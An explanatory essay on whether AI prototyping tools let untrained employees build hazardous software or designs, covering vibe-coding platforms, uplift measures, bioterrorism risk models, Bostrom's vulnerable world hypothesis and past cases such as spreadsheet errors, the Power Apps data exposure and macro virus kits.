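# Whether giving employees AI prototyping tools changes who can build hazardous systems

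## What AI prototyping at work is and what counts as a hazardous system

AI prototyping means describing a program or design in ordinary language and having an artificial intelligence (AI) system produce a working version. Most of these systems are large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and computer code and write new text and code on request. Employees who wanted a small piece of software once had to ask the software department, buy something similar, or learn to program. Now they can type a paragraph and have a working web application that day. Employers, AI companies and governments have to ask whether this changes who can build things that hurt other people, by mistake or on purpose.

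### From a request to a web address

Suppose a clerk at a wholesale firm wants to stop tracking deliveries in a spreadsheet. The clerk opens Lovable, a service on which people build web applications by chatting with an AI, and asks for a tool that lists each delivery with its customer, address, driver and date. Drivers should be able to tick off deliveries, and customers should be able to look up their own. Lovable's documentation has a tutorial for a very similar job, a customer-management tool that the user builds entirely by prompting. The clerk would go through roughly the following steps.

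| Stage | What the clerk does | What a programmer once decided and the AI or the platform now decides |
|---|---|---|
| First version | Types the request | The programming language, the screens, the structure of the code, the ready-made components |
| Data | Lists the details to keep | Which tables the database has, how they connect, what each column may hold |
| Login | Asks for a sign-in page | How the application checks identity and who may open an account |
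| Access rules | Often nothing | Which users can read, add, change or delete which records |
| Automation | Asks for a daily email of late deliveries | The code that runs unattended on the server and the data it can reach |
| Publication | Clicks twice | The web address, the hosting, the encryption of traffic, and the audience unless the clerk changes it |

The clerk loses little by handing over most of this. The warehouse staff don't care which component displays the calendar, and the hosting is probably better than a small firm would set up for itself. Handing over the access rules is riskier. By default, Lovable lets its AI create the database, change its structure and access policies, and configure sign-in without asking. A user can switch any of these permissions to "ask each time", but a clerk who has never seen an access policy has no good way to judge one.

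In simple cases the AI makes the same choice a careful programmer would. Lovable explains that for a contact form, the AI sets the rules so that visitors can send a message but cannot read, change or delete one. The delivery tool is harder because drivers, customers and office staff should each see a different part of the same table. If the clerk asks only for a login, the AI could meet that request with an application that shows every logged-in customer the addresses of all the others. The application will also look right on the clerk's screen, since the clerk is supposed to see everything.

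When a user publishes an application, Lovable suggests an address and runs a quick automatic scan for problems such as mistakes in the database's access rules. Findings do not block publication by default. If critical ones remain, the user can view them, have Lovable try to fix them, or publish anyway. Company administrators can remove the option to publish anyway, and new workspaces on the Enterprise plan start without it. Lovable's *Can I restrict who can access my published app?* states that published applications are public unless users restrict them. Replit, a competitor, makes applications public by default in a personal workspace and private by default in an organization's. A clerk who signed up to Replit alone, with a private email address, therefore publishes to the public by default.

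Speed is a large part of the appeal. Lovable's co-founder Fabian Hedin told a conference that a first version takes a few hours or a day and a later change takes about ten minutes, whereas such changes used to wait months in an engineering queue (Constantin, 2026, *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'*). In many firms, that queue was also the only point at which someone with training looked at the idea.

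### The terms and their near neighbours

The clerk is vibe coding, which means prototyping software with AI and accepting the generated code without reading or understanding it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the phrase in February 2025, and people soon used it for any programming with AI. Willison (2025), a software developer, objected within weeks that this blurred a useful distinction, and later defined vibe coding in *Two publishers and three authors fail to understand what “vibe coding” means* as generating code "without caring about the code that is produced". The most similar practice is AI-assisted programming, in which a developer uses the same models but still designs the program and reviews the generated code.

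The border between vibe coding and professional work with AI shifts in practice. Willison (2026) reported, with some discomfort, that the two had begun to converge in Willison's own projects. Researchers also have trouble telling them apart from outside. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, counted a project as vibe-coded if an AI wrote its first version and at least 90% of both its later changes and its lines of code. That rule can't show whether a person read the code, so an expert who let an AI write everything and then checked every line would be classified with the clerk.

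A citizen developer is an employee outside the software department who builds applications for work. The term depends on the person's job rather than the tool, so it includes a finance analyst who writes elaborate spreadsheet macros but not a professional programmer who vibe codes. Before AI, many citizen developers used no-code tools, which let people assemble a program from prepared blocks. Hedin conceded that those tools allowed firmer guardrails. A block can do only what its maker built into it, whereas an AI that writes new code isn't limited to a fixed set of functions.

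A chatbot asked for a delivery tracker will print code, which the user must then copy elsewhere and run, bringing back any error messages. A coding agent writes, runs and corrects the code itself over many steps until the program works. Both may use the same underlying model. The agent saves time for a professional, but for the clerk it removes the steps where the attempt would probably have ended.

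An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. This is different from a model that is merely free to use. A free chatbot runs on its maker's computers, so the maker can watch for abuse, refuse requests or close an account. The maker of an open-weight model can't do any of this once someone has downloaded it.

AI prototyping also covers designs for physical things, such as a machine bracket, a circuit board or a protein. With software, the AI's output is already the product and can be copied for free, but a physical design still has to be made. Someone must cut or print the bracket, order and solder the board, or produce the protein in a laboratory and test whether it behaves as predicted. Each of those steps needs equipment, materials and usually some manual skill, and a failed attempt uses up time and supplies in a way that a failed program does not.

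### How many people build this way

There is no good 2026 figure for how many non-technical employees build software with AI. The sound surveys measure AI use in general. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on random samples of US employees, reports that as of August 2026, 16% used AI daily in their jobs, 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. These figures don't distinguish employees who have a chatbot shorten an email from those who build a payroll system with AI. Daily use was 44% in the technology sector and between 8% and 17% in most others.

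Businesses report less AI use than employees do. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures, via the bank Goldman Sachs, showing that 25.0% of US establishments use AI. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The Bureau widened its question in November 2025 to cover any business function, so earlier figures are not comparable. The gap between a quarter of workplaces and half of employees is plausible, because large workplaces employ more people and staff can use AI without their employer having adopted it.

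The vendors' figures come closer to measuring how much people build. Lovable reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026, according to Deng and colleagues. By November its head of growth, Verna (2026), in *How did Lovable grow so fast?*, reported 1.2 million new projects a week, or about 170,000 a day, and more than a billion monthly visits to applications built with it. A new project may be only a few minutes' experiment. When Deng and colleagues collected vibe-coded web applications from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, they found 984 of 8,695 live on the public internet, about 11%. That share may not hold for Lovable as a whole, because they kept only projects with some documentation and a history of changes, and a clerk is unlikely to use GitHub.

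Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) puts 80% of these builders in "self-identified non-technical roles". A role is a poor guide to skill, since a founder or designer may program well. Over half of the users who answered Lovable's survey were building a business, and another quarter had side projects they hoped would make money. That leaves perhaps a fifth for everything else, such as a clerk's delivery tool. Retool, which sells software for building internal company tools, surveyed 1,128 people for its 2025 report. McKeon's *The building revolution* reports that almost half of the non-engineers could now build solutions themselves. All 1,128 already used Retool, so the share is probably higher than among non-engineers in general.

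Most very large American companies have at least one employee who prototypes with AI. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) reports that employees at nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, use its service. According to Hedin, Deutsche Telekom alone has built more than 2,000 applications on it.

### What a job adds to public access

Anyone can open a free account on such a service and get much the same code that the clerk gets. Employment adds very little to a person's ability to produce a program, but it does extend what that program can reach.

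That reach includes data, credentials and connections to other systems. The delivery tracker would hold a few invented rows if the clerk built it at home, but at work it holds the addresses of real customers. Credentials are the passwords and access keys that let a person or a program act in the company's name. Lovable has built links to Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, Salesforce and the payment service Stripe, so a tool that a clerk makes in an afternoon can read or change records in systems that the company spent years securing. Hedin pointed out in Constantin's report that anyone who can edit an application also indirectly gains access to its data. A colleague whom the clerk invites to tidy up the layout can therefore read the customer list.

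Paid accounts raise limits on use, but on business plans they also bring controls that a private user lacks, such as restricting an application's audience to staff. The clerk's project may well be safer on the company's account than on the clerk's own. However, staff often find the tool by themselves, Hedin said, and their companies come to Lovable later, with thousands of applications already built, and ask what to do. The security firm Red Access was researching this kind of unauthorized use when it found exposed company applications. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* describes a shipping company's application that listed which vessels were due at which ports, which would have looked familiar to the clerk.

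The same additions matter differently to a person who intends harm, because a dishonest employee already has access to the target, while a criminal outside the organization can use the public tools but still has to find a way in.

### Where a system becomes hazardous

A hazardous system is software or a physical thing that can seriously harm others, either through a defect (an accidental hazard) or by design (a deliberate one). The threshold for serious harm is imprecise. Red Access found applications open to strangers, including one with a couple's plans for a holiday in Belgium and another with a hospital's summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Both were exposed in much the same way, but only the hospital's application meets the definition.

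A payroll tool that shows everyone's salary to anybody who has the link is an accidental hazard. Its builder wanted to pay people correctly but got an access rule wrong, or didn't know there was one. A program that locks a victim's files and demands money for their return is a deliberate hazard, because it does harm when it works as its author intended.

A security tester's scanner, which checks computers for known weaknesses and lists them, is harder to classify. A firm that hires the tester can use the list to repair its own machines, but an intruder can use the same kind of list to break into someone else's network. The scanner is best considered a deliberate hazard when someone builds or uses it to scan systems without their owners' permission. The code and the request for it may not reveal that purpose or lack of permission, so a rule that considers only a program's text will stop some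 honest testers or let some intruders through, and probably both.

Technical sophistication doesn't indicate whether a system is hazardous either. Red Access also found phishing sites, which trick people into giving up personal information, that someone had built with Lovable to imitate Bank of America, FedEx and other brands. Such a page can be little more than a form under a copied logo, which makes it simpler than the clerk's delivery tool.

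Accidental and deliberate hazards should be considered separately because a builder's skill affects them in opposite ways. Less skilled builders make more dangerous mistakes, so inexperience increases accidental hazards. It usually reduces deliberate ones, because an extortion program that crashes when opened can't be used to extort anyone, although a badly written one can also destroy files that its author meant to return. An AI that writes sound code should therefore make the average clerk's application safer, but it should also make the average would-be extortionist more effective. The total number of accidents could still rise because many more people are building applications.

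## The argument that wider access enlarges the set of people who can do harm

The case for restricting AI prototyping tools rests on four premises.

1. Access to the tools lets untrained people produce working software and designs.
2. For some hazardous systems, lack of that skill was the bottleneck, meaning the requirement that stopped most people who tried.
3. Some of the people who are newly able would cause harm, by mistake or on purpose.
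4. A gate at some point would prevent more harm than the useful work it blocks, and people could not easily avoid it.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the capable population grows, meaning that more people would succeed if they tried to build a given hazardous system. Premise 3 explains why the size of that population matters. A gate is a condition that someone must meet before they may use a model, publish an application, connect it to data or buy a material. A gate could still be a bad idea even if premises 1 to 3 were true, so anyone who proposes one also needs premise 4.

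### Where each premise is weakest

Premise 1 looks the safest, since clerks already publish working applications, but their success may not carry over to hazardous programs. A clerk can retry a broken delivery tracker all week, whereas an intruder's program that fails may set off an alarm. People who can't read code also struggle to tell a correct program from one that merely runs. And those who persist with these tools may have been nearly able to program already, in which case the tools contributed less to their success. Coding agents weaken this objection, since they fix many errors themselves, but trials with novices are needed to show how much they weaken it for hazardous programs.

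A harder objection to premise 2 is that, for many kinds of harm, lack of skill was never what stopped people. Peter Bergen recounts in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists and had hundreds of millions of dollars, yet its nerve gas attack on the crowded Tokyo subway in 1995 killed only 13 people. If skill and money together did not produce a weapon of mass destruction, a chatbot that supplied only skill might not have done so either. Other killers needed very little skill. Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016. That is about ten times as many as died in the 2001 anthrax attacks, which the FBI attributed to a leading biological weapons researcher.

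The prediction that amateurs will soon become dangerous also predates chatbots. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) quotes a 2003 article that described the home molecular laboratory as "not far off", and lists the idea that do-it-yourself biologists could equip bioterrorists as one of the field's myths.

One model gives a reason why the prediction could fail for a long time and then come true. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, treated a biological attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. They found that the likely culprit is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous, but that weak actors quickly become the likelier culprits as the number of steps falls. As an invented example, suppose an expert has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step and a novice 30%, and novices outnumber experts by a thousand to one. With ten steps, each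 expert is about 59,000 times as likely to finish as each novice, so experts account for nearly all the successes. With three steps, each expert is only 27 times as likely to finish, so there are about 37 successful novices for every successful expert. An AI that carries out most of the steps for its user has much the same effect as shortening the chain.

This works only if the steps are about equally difficult. As Montague (2023) points out, Sandberg and Nelson conceded that one step much harder than the others might invalidate their conclusion. If that step is obtaining a material, help with the other nine changes little. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible for someone who already has everything except the skill, such as a dishonest clerk with a login to the customer database. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats insiders as a distinct risk because they can bypass verification,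 authorization and monitoring.

Premise 3 is hardly controversial for mistakes, but it is open to doubt for deliberate harm. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, says the best objection is that people with bad motives may not use the tools. He thinks most violent individuals may lack the patience for a process that takes months, even with an AI guiding them. They may also prefer guns to biological weapons, which could infect the attacker and are hard to aim at particular people. Amodei nevertheless considers this flimsy protection, because motives can change and ideological terrorists often plan for a long time.

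The problem with premise 4 is that a gate would block many honest people. Suppose that one user in 10,000 intends harm. A gate that excludes everyone then blocks 9,999 honest users for each malicious one. If each honest user loses work worth $1,000, stopping one malicious user costs about $10 million. That cost doubles if half of the malicious users switch to an open-weight model while the honest users give up. Ten million dollars is a high cost for protecting one customer list but a low one for preventing an epidemic. A quick check that lets most honest people through would cost far less.

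### Uplift depends on the baseline

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm with a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), beyond what conventional tools already enable. They express it as a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

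The people without AI still have search engines, documentation and whatever else they would normally use. A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means that people with AI did five times as well as people without it. If people without AI cannot do the task at all, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a "novel-capability flag" that warrants the highest level of scrutiny.

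Skill uplift lets a person do something they could not do before, while scale uplift lets them do faster, or more often, what they could already do. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar distinction, in different terms, between an AI that supplies information a person lacks and one that speeds up work the person could do more slowly. Experts on online abuse described both kinds of uplift in interviews for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026). One said of abusers, "They're doing it more because now it's easier for them to do it", which is scale uplift. Attackers can now also produce material in languages they don't speak, which is skill uplift.

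Only skill uplift enlarges the capable population. Scale uplift leaves the same people capable and increases the harm that each can do, which may be just as bad for the victims but calls for different remedies. Common measures can blur the two. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use these:

- Efficacy uplift = chance that an attack succeeds with AI ÷ chance without it
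- Volume uplift = (attempts per attacker × number of attackers) with AI ÷ the same product without it

A volume uplift of 2 could mean twice as many attackers or the same attackers being twice as active. Murray and colleagues estimated these two effects separately for nine types of cyberattack and found no consistent tendency for AI to help low-level attackers more than high-level ones. This is only weak evidence against the common assumption that beginners always gain most, because human experts supplied estimates for just one of the nine types and language models playing experts supplied the rest. Murray and colleagues, who call their results illustrative, made estimates for both the AI of 2025 and a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task in two cybersecurity benchmarks.

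A model's measured uplift can depend more on the baseline than on the model. For example, if 5% of novices complete a task with a new model, 0.1% with a search engine, and 4% with last year's model, which anyone can download, the new model's uplift is 50 times against the search engine and 1.25 times against the old model. The first figure measures how much difference AI in general has made. A company deciding whether to restrict access to its new model needs the second, which measures what withholding that model would achieve.

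In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) want researchers to define the baseline and the participants before a study begins. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In their study, the comparison group had a traditional search engine, and non-experts in biology had to have passed at least one relevant college-level course without completing a degree in the field. They measured both how well people planned from scratch with a model and how much a model improved a plan that people had written without one. Participants revised those plans on a second day, but no group spent a second day revising without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

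If none of 30 unaided participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 10%, so an infinite ratio of aided to unaided success may only mean that the trial was small. Someone also has to decide how much uplift is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes a company framework for setting its danger thresholds at "material uplift" without specifying how much counts as material.

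### Counting the people who could do it

A formula turns success rates into a number of people:

capable population = sum over groups of (group size × chance of success)

Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees. A program that automatically copies records out of its customer database and sends them elsewhere could be used to supply a mailing list or to steal the records. All figures below are invented.

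| Group | People | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Capable without AI | Capable with AI | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 200 | 50% | 60% | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 0.1% | 5% | about 10 | 490 | 50 | 4.9 |
| Whole firm | 10,000 | 1.1% | 6.1% | about 110 | 610 | 5.6 | 5 |

Non-programmers rise from 9% to 80% of the capable people. But 95% of non-programmers still fail, so a manager who watched a few of them try could reasonably conclude that the tool had changed nothing.

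The last two columns show that the programmers gained twice as much as their colleagues in percentage points but hardly anything as a ratio. Neither column shows that AI made 20 more programmers and 480 more of their colleagues capable, because those numbers also depend on the size of each group. Ratios also understate gains among skilled people, since a group that succeeds half the time without AI can at most double its success rate. Vaccaro and colleagues give fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect. A rule triggered only by fivefold uplift would never apply to such a group, even if AI made every member capable.

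*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that governments and other well-resourced groups may gain less from AI in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that a modest improvement could matter more when they already have specialists and advanced laboratories. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each type of user.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), from the research organization GovAI, applies this kind of count to a real danger, that individuals or very small groups would engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. It supposes an AI that raises the share of people able to synthesize a virus from 20% to 40% among about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, from 1% to 11% among 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and from 0.1% to 1% among 200 million others. The estimated number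 of people who could engineer such a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000. These estimates are judgments about a hypothetical AI, and the 90% range for the larger figure is roughly 200,000 to 4.9 million.

The formula also counts only people who could succeed alone. It misses, for example, a group of five colleagues who each lack a different skill but might succeed together.

### How rare ill intent is

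People can cause harm without intending to. If each capable employee in the invented firm built one such program, and one program in a hundred accidentally exposed customers' records, the number of exposures would rise from about one to six.

Theft is much rarer under any reasonable assumption. If one employee in 10,000 is willing to steal, regardless of skill, the expected number of people who are both willing and able rises from 0.011 to 0.061. About one such firm in 91 had a capable thief before AI, and about one in 16 has one afterwards.

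Intent and skill may be correlated, however. The next table keeps the average at one in 10,000 and changes who the would-be thieves are.

| Assumption about would-be thieves | Capable thieves per firm without AI | With AI | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common in both groups | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0.050 | 5.6 |
| Ten times as common among programmers | 0.086 | 0.143 | 0.058 | 1.7 |
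| Ten times as common among everyone else | 0.002 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 25 |
| Equally common, but the non-programmers among them succeed with AI only 1% of the time, instead of 5% | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 2 |

The way ill intent is divided between programmers and non-programmers greatly changes the ratio but barely changes the number of thieves that AI adds, because non-programmers make up 98% of the staff and their rate of ill intent must be close to the average. In the bottom row, people who want to steal are worse than their colleagues at using the tool, perhaps because they are impulsive, and the increase shrinks to about a fifth. Patience, which Amodei doubts violent people have, would therefore matter more than whether experts are better behaved than beginners.

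Amodei thinks experts are less likely than other people to attempt mass killing, because someone able to release a plague is probably disciplined, with a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" has the motive but lacks the ability, which Amodei fears AI will supply.

Bergen's article in CTC Sentinel contains evidence that seems to count against this argument. In 2006 Bergen and a colleague examined the education of 79 terrorists behind five major attacks, including September 11. All the masterminds had degrees. More than half of the 79 had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees, most often in engineering.

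Amodei answers that if successful attacks require ability, the people who succeed will be able people, whatever the incapable ones want. In the invented firm, for example, programmers are 2% of the staff. Even if they are only a tenth as likely as their colleagues to be thieves, they make up half of the capable thieves before AI. The education of successful attackers is therefore poor evidence of how inclined educated people are to attack. This selection effect may not explain all of Bergen's figures, though, because bombings require much less expertise than a plague.

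Righetti agrees with Bergen on the direction of the link. Righetti assumes that each year 0.3 in a million laboratory biologists with doctorates would try to make such a virus, compared with 0.03 in a million science graduates and 0.01 in a million others. In the model, AI doubles the two lower rates, presumably because people are more likely to try what looks feasible. The annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1%. This sevenfold increase is smaller than the elevenfold growth in the number of capable people because most of the newcomers belong to groups less inclined to try.

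These rates are hundreds or thousands of times lower than the one in 10,000 assumed for the thieves. The rate of ill intent varies by crime, so a figure for data theft can't be applied to mass murder.

The main disagreement about the worst crimes is why they have been so rare. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits, and holds that large numbers of people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. In contrast, most of the Swiss life scientists who took part in the project behind *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* considered the risk of misuse very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. Some pointed out that many of the tools had been around for years and that only one large case, the anthrax letters, had come out of research. That is decent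 evidence that trained biologists rarely use their skills to kill, but we can infer little from it about the people whom AI would newly equip.

Some people want to kill strangers without any political program. Ware (2025), in *A Terrorism of Vengeance*, argues that the term "nihilistic violent extremism" fits many recent attacks in the United States, including many school shootings. It is less clear that such people would spend months in a laboratory. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, objects to the fixation on AI-made pandemics and quotes two specialists, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who think AI companies focus too much on lone terrorists using viruses and neglect states and organized groups.

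Attacks have been rare, but the historical record can't show whether that is because few people were willing to carry them out or because few were able to. Nobody has measured how many people would commit mass murder if it were easy. There is less uncertainty about data theft, fraud and similar crimes, because many people already commit them.

### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

If almost anyone could build a very destructive weapon, a few people with ill intent could cause a disaster. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Bostrom (2019) imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons.

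In Bostrom's story, the physicist Leo Szilard sees the danger first and tries to keep the discovery secret, but he can't persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. Governments could ban nuclear physics, but the physicists would work out the reason, and scientists abroad would find the method themselves. Governments could also confiscate glass and batteries, but they would never get all of them. Sooner or later, extortionists, nihilists and people who "want to see what would happen" destroy many cities.

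Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". If one person in a million belonged to this group and everyone alive could build the bomb, there would be about 8,000 such people. Bostrom observes that the same rate would not be very alarming if only a handful of actors could build it. In the thought experiment, everyone can, so willingness is the only limit and even one willing person in a million is too many.

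The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. Bostrom compares two harder versions of his thought experiment, in which a semi-skilled team of five needs a whole year to make the weapon. If the result is one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If it is a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years, since only one team has to succeed. Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Almost nothing a clerk could build and publish by mistake would come close to that, so the thought experiment supports strict controls on a few technologies at most.

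As Bostrom says, it is an open question whether any technology is like this. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls such technologies "recipes for ruin" and contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that they are extremely unlikely to turn up. Nielsen doesn't find the friendly version obvious, and gives the example of a planet with magnesium sand and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Fire would be practically unknown there, and the inhabitants would have no reason to fear it until they learned enough chemistry to burn the whole surface. The danger also depends on circumstances, not just the laws of nature. For example, a population's existing immunity helps determine whether a new germ can cause a pandemic. Nielsen recalls that the American weapons designer Ted Taylor thought a crude nuclear bomb alarmingly simple for anyone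 who already had the plutonium. If Taylor was right, the difficulty of getting the material has done more than the difficulty of the design to keep such bombs out of private hands.

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. The warning is somewhat persuasive, because Bostrom thinks a general ability to cope with such inventions would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. A government with that power could do great harm itself, even if the feared invention never arrived.

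Ćirković, an astronomer, has two milder proposals. One is to map possible technologies in advance so that people know which ones are dangerous. The other is to shrink the apocalyptic residual through deradicalization. Bostrom sees only limited promise in changing people's motives. A program that deradicalized nine in ten of the 8,000 would still leave 800, and Bostrom's scenario takes only a few hundred people who each destroy a city.

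## What earlier tools for non-programmers changed

Bostrom's technology that would let anyone destroy a city was hypothetical, but tools that let untrained people produce ordinary software have been used in offices for about sixty years and in crime for about thirty. Their history shows what happened to the number of builders (premise 1) and to the harm those builders caused (premise 3) when programming became easier.

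### Office programs before AI

In the mid-1960s the American company Mathematica developed RAMIS, a language in which a few lines of near-English could create a database or print a complicated report. An employee could learn it in days, and large companies often had several hundred users. James Martin, a consultant who had worked for IBM, summed up the ambition in the title of his 1982 book, *Application Development Without Programmers*. These employees' programs mostly drew figures from the company's own records, so the main danger was probably that a manager would believe a wrong figure.

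Spreadsheets brought that danger to almost every office. A formula in a cell is a line of code, though few people who type one think of it that way. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) compiles seven audits of spreadsheets that organizations used, in which auditors found errors in 24% of 367 files. That figure is too low, because most of the older audits used methods that were unlikely to catch most errors. More recent auditors, who generally used better methods, found errors in at least 86% of files. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) gives a figure of 94% for another set of audits.

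Such figures don't require careless people. In three of the audits, between 1.1% and 2.5% of cells contained an original error. If each formula has the same independent chance *e* of being wrong, then for a spreadsheet with *n* formulas:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, a spreadsheet of 100 formulas has a 63% chance of containing a mistake, and one of 300 formulas has a 95% chance. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) mentions more than 20 field studies in which professional programmers also got a few percent of their lines wrong, even in carefully developed code. Non-programmers' main disadvantage may therefore be that nobody tests their work. A software department usually tests a program before anyone relies on it, whereas a budget spreadsheet often goes straight to the person who asked for it.

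*Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) describes a 1999 experiment that found no significant differences in error rates among undergraduates, MBA students with little or no experience of building spreadsheets, and MBA students with at least 250 hours of it. Working together seemed to help more than experience. In a 1997 experiment, undergraduates got 5.6% of cells wrong alone, 3.8% in pairs and 1.9% in groups of four. Even so, 64% of the spreadsheets built by groups of four contained an error, compared with 79% of those built by one person, and with only 11 groups of four, that difference could be due to chance.

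Most of these mistakes did no serious harm. *Sarbanes-Oxley* reports that two experienced spreadsheet auditors independently gave figures suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets contain what one of them called "show stopper" errors. But one omission in a spreadsheet audited in 1995 would have caused an error of more than $1 billion, according to *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations* (2010). Only 1.2% of that spreadsheet's cells were wrong, compared with an average of 5.2% across the audits the paper lists, so a low error rate did not rule out an expensive error.

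### The Power Apps exposure

Low-code platforms such as Microsoft Power Apps let people with little or no programming experience publish on the web. A business unit could build a "portal", a website where customers, suppliers, employees or citizens fill in forms and look up records. During the COVID-19 pandemic, public bodies used portals for contact tracing and vaccination appointments.

On May 24, 2021, an analyst at the security firm UpGuard found a portal that showed personal information to anonymous visitors. UpGuard's *By Design* (2021) traces the cause to a confusing pair of settings. Portals kept their data in tables, and the tables' default permissions kept strangers out. But builders displayed the data through lists, which did not apply those permissions unless the builder turned them on for each list. If the builder left them off and turned on a feed that let other programs fetch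 the list, anyone could read it. A builder who had checked only the table would have thought the data was safe.

UpGuard found more than a thousand lists open to anonymous visitors, across a few hundred portals. Some of this exposure was harmless, since a health department wants the public to see where its vaccination sites are. UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on June 24. Microsoft closed the case five days later because it had decided the behavior was "by design". UpGuard then spent weeks working out which lists were sensitive and contacting their owners. It notified 47 organizations, whose portals exposed 38 million records in total.

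Indiana's portal exposed contact-tracing data on 749,618 people. A portal belonging to the trucking company J.B. Hunt held 253,288 entries formatted like US Social Security numbers. Microsoft had made the same mistake on a payroll support site with 332,000 contacts. The number of people affected was probably well below 38 million, because one person can appear in several lists. Indiana's two main lists, for example, held about 1.09 million records on those 749,618 people.

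The large exposure caused little known harm. Indiana's health department used Microsoft's access logs to confirm that nobody except UpGuard had accessed its data, and UpGuard described no theft from the other portals.

Untrained staff were not solely to blame. American Airlines and Ford were among the 47, and several government bodies told UpGuard that they had reviewed their portals' security without noticing the problem. Microsoft had also put a warning in its documentation. Since security reviewers missed the problem, a short course for clerks would probably not have prevented it.

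Microsoft told Healthcare IT News that only a small subset of customers had used this configuration and that its main design tool already had strong privacy settings by default (Jercich, *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records*). But it also released a tool that checks portals for open lists and made new portals apply table permissions by default. Builders can still make a list public.

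Some builders went on to expose data in other ways. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Microsoft Power Pages Data Exposure Reviewed* describes later leaks from Power Pages, the portals' new name, in which builders had granted anonymous visitors excessive permissions or added insecure code. One company that provides services to Britain's National Health Service exposed information on more than 1.1 million employees. The safer default can't prevent a leak when a builder misunderstands the permissions and grants too many.

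### From office macros to virus kits

Office workers wrote macros, small programs stored inside documents, to automate dull jobs such as formatting a monthly report. Because a macro traveled with its document, it could run on the computer of anyone who opened it. From 1995, virus writers used macros to spread their own code from one Word file to the next. Smitshoek (2001), in *Malicious Code*, noted that many Microsoft products could run embedded code automatically and that vendors left this ability on by default for convenience. Microsoft did not begin blocking macros in files from the internet by default until 2022.

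Meanwhile, people who could not write a virus started using viruses written by others. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes the criminal hackers of the 1980s as a small group of fairly skilled enthusiasts who built their own tools. As the web grew in the 1990s, they were joined by newcomers, whom the older hackers called "skids" and who began by running tools they barely understood.

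Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old Dutchman who said he knew nothing about programming, made the Anna Kournikova worm of February 2001 with a kit written by an 18-year-old in Argentina. According to Smitshoek, de Wit only had to fill in some fields and let the kit build the worm. It arrived as an email attachment disguised as a photograph of the Russian tennis player, and when someone opened it, the worm sent itself to everyone in their address book.

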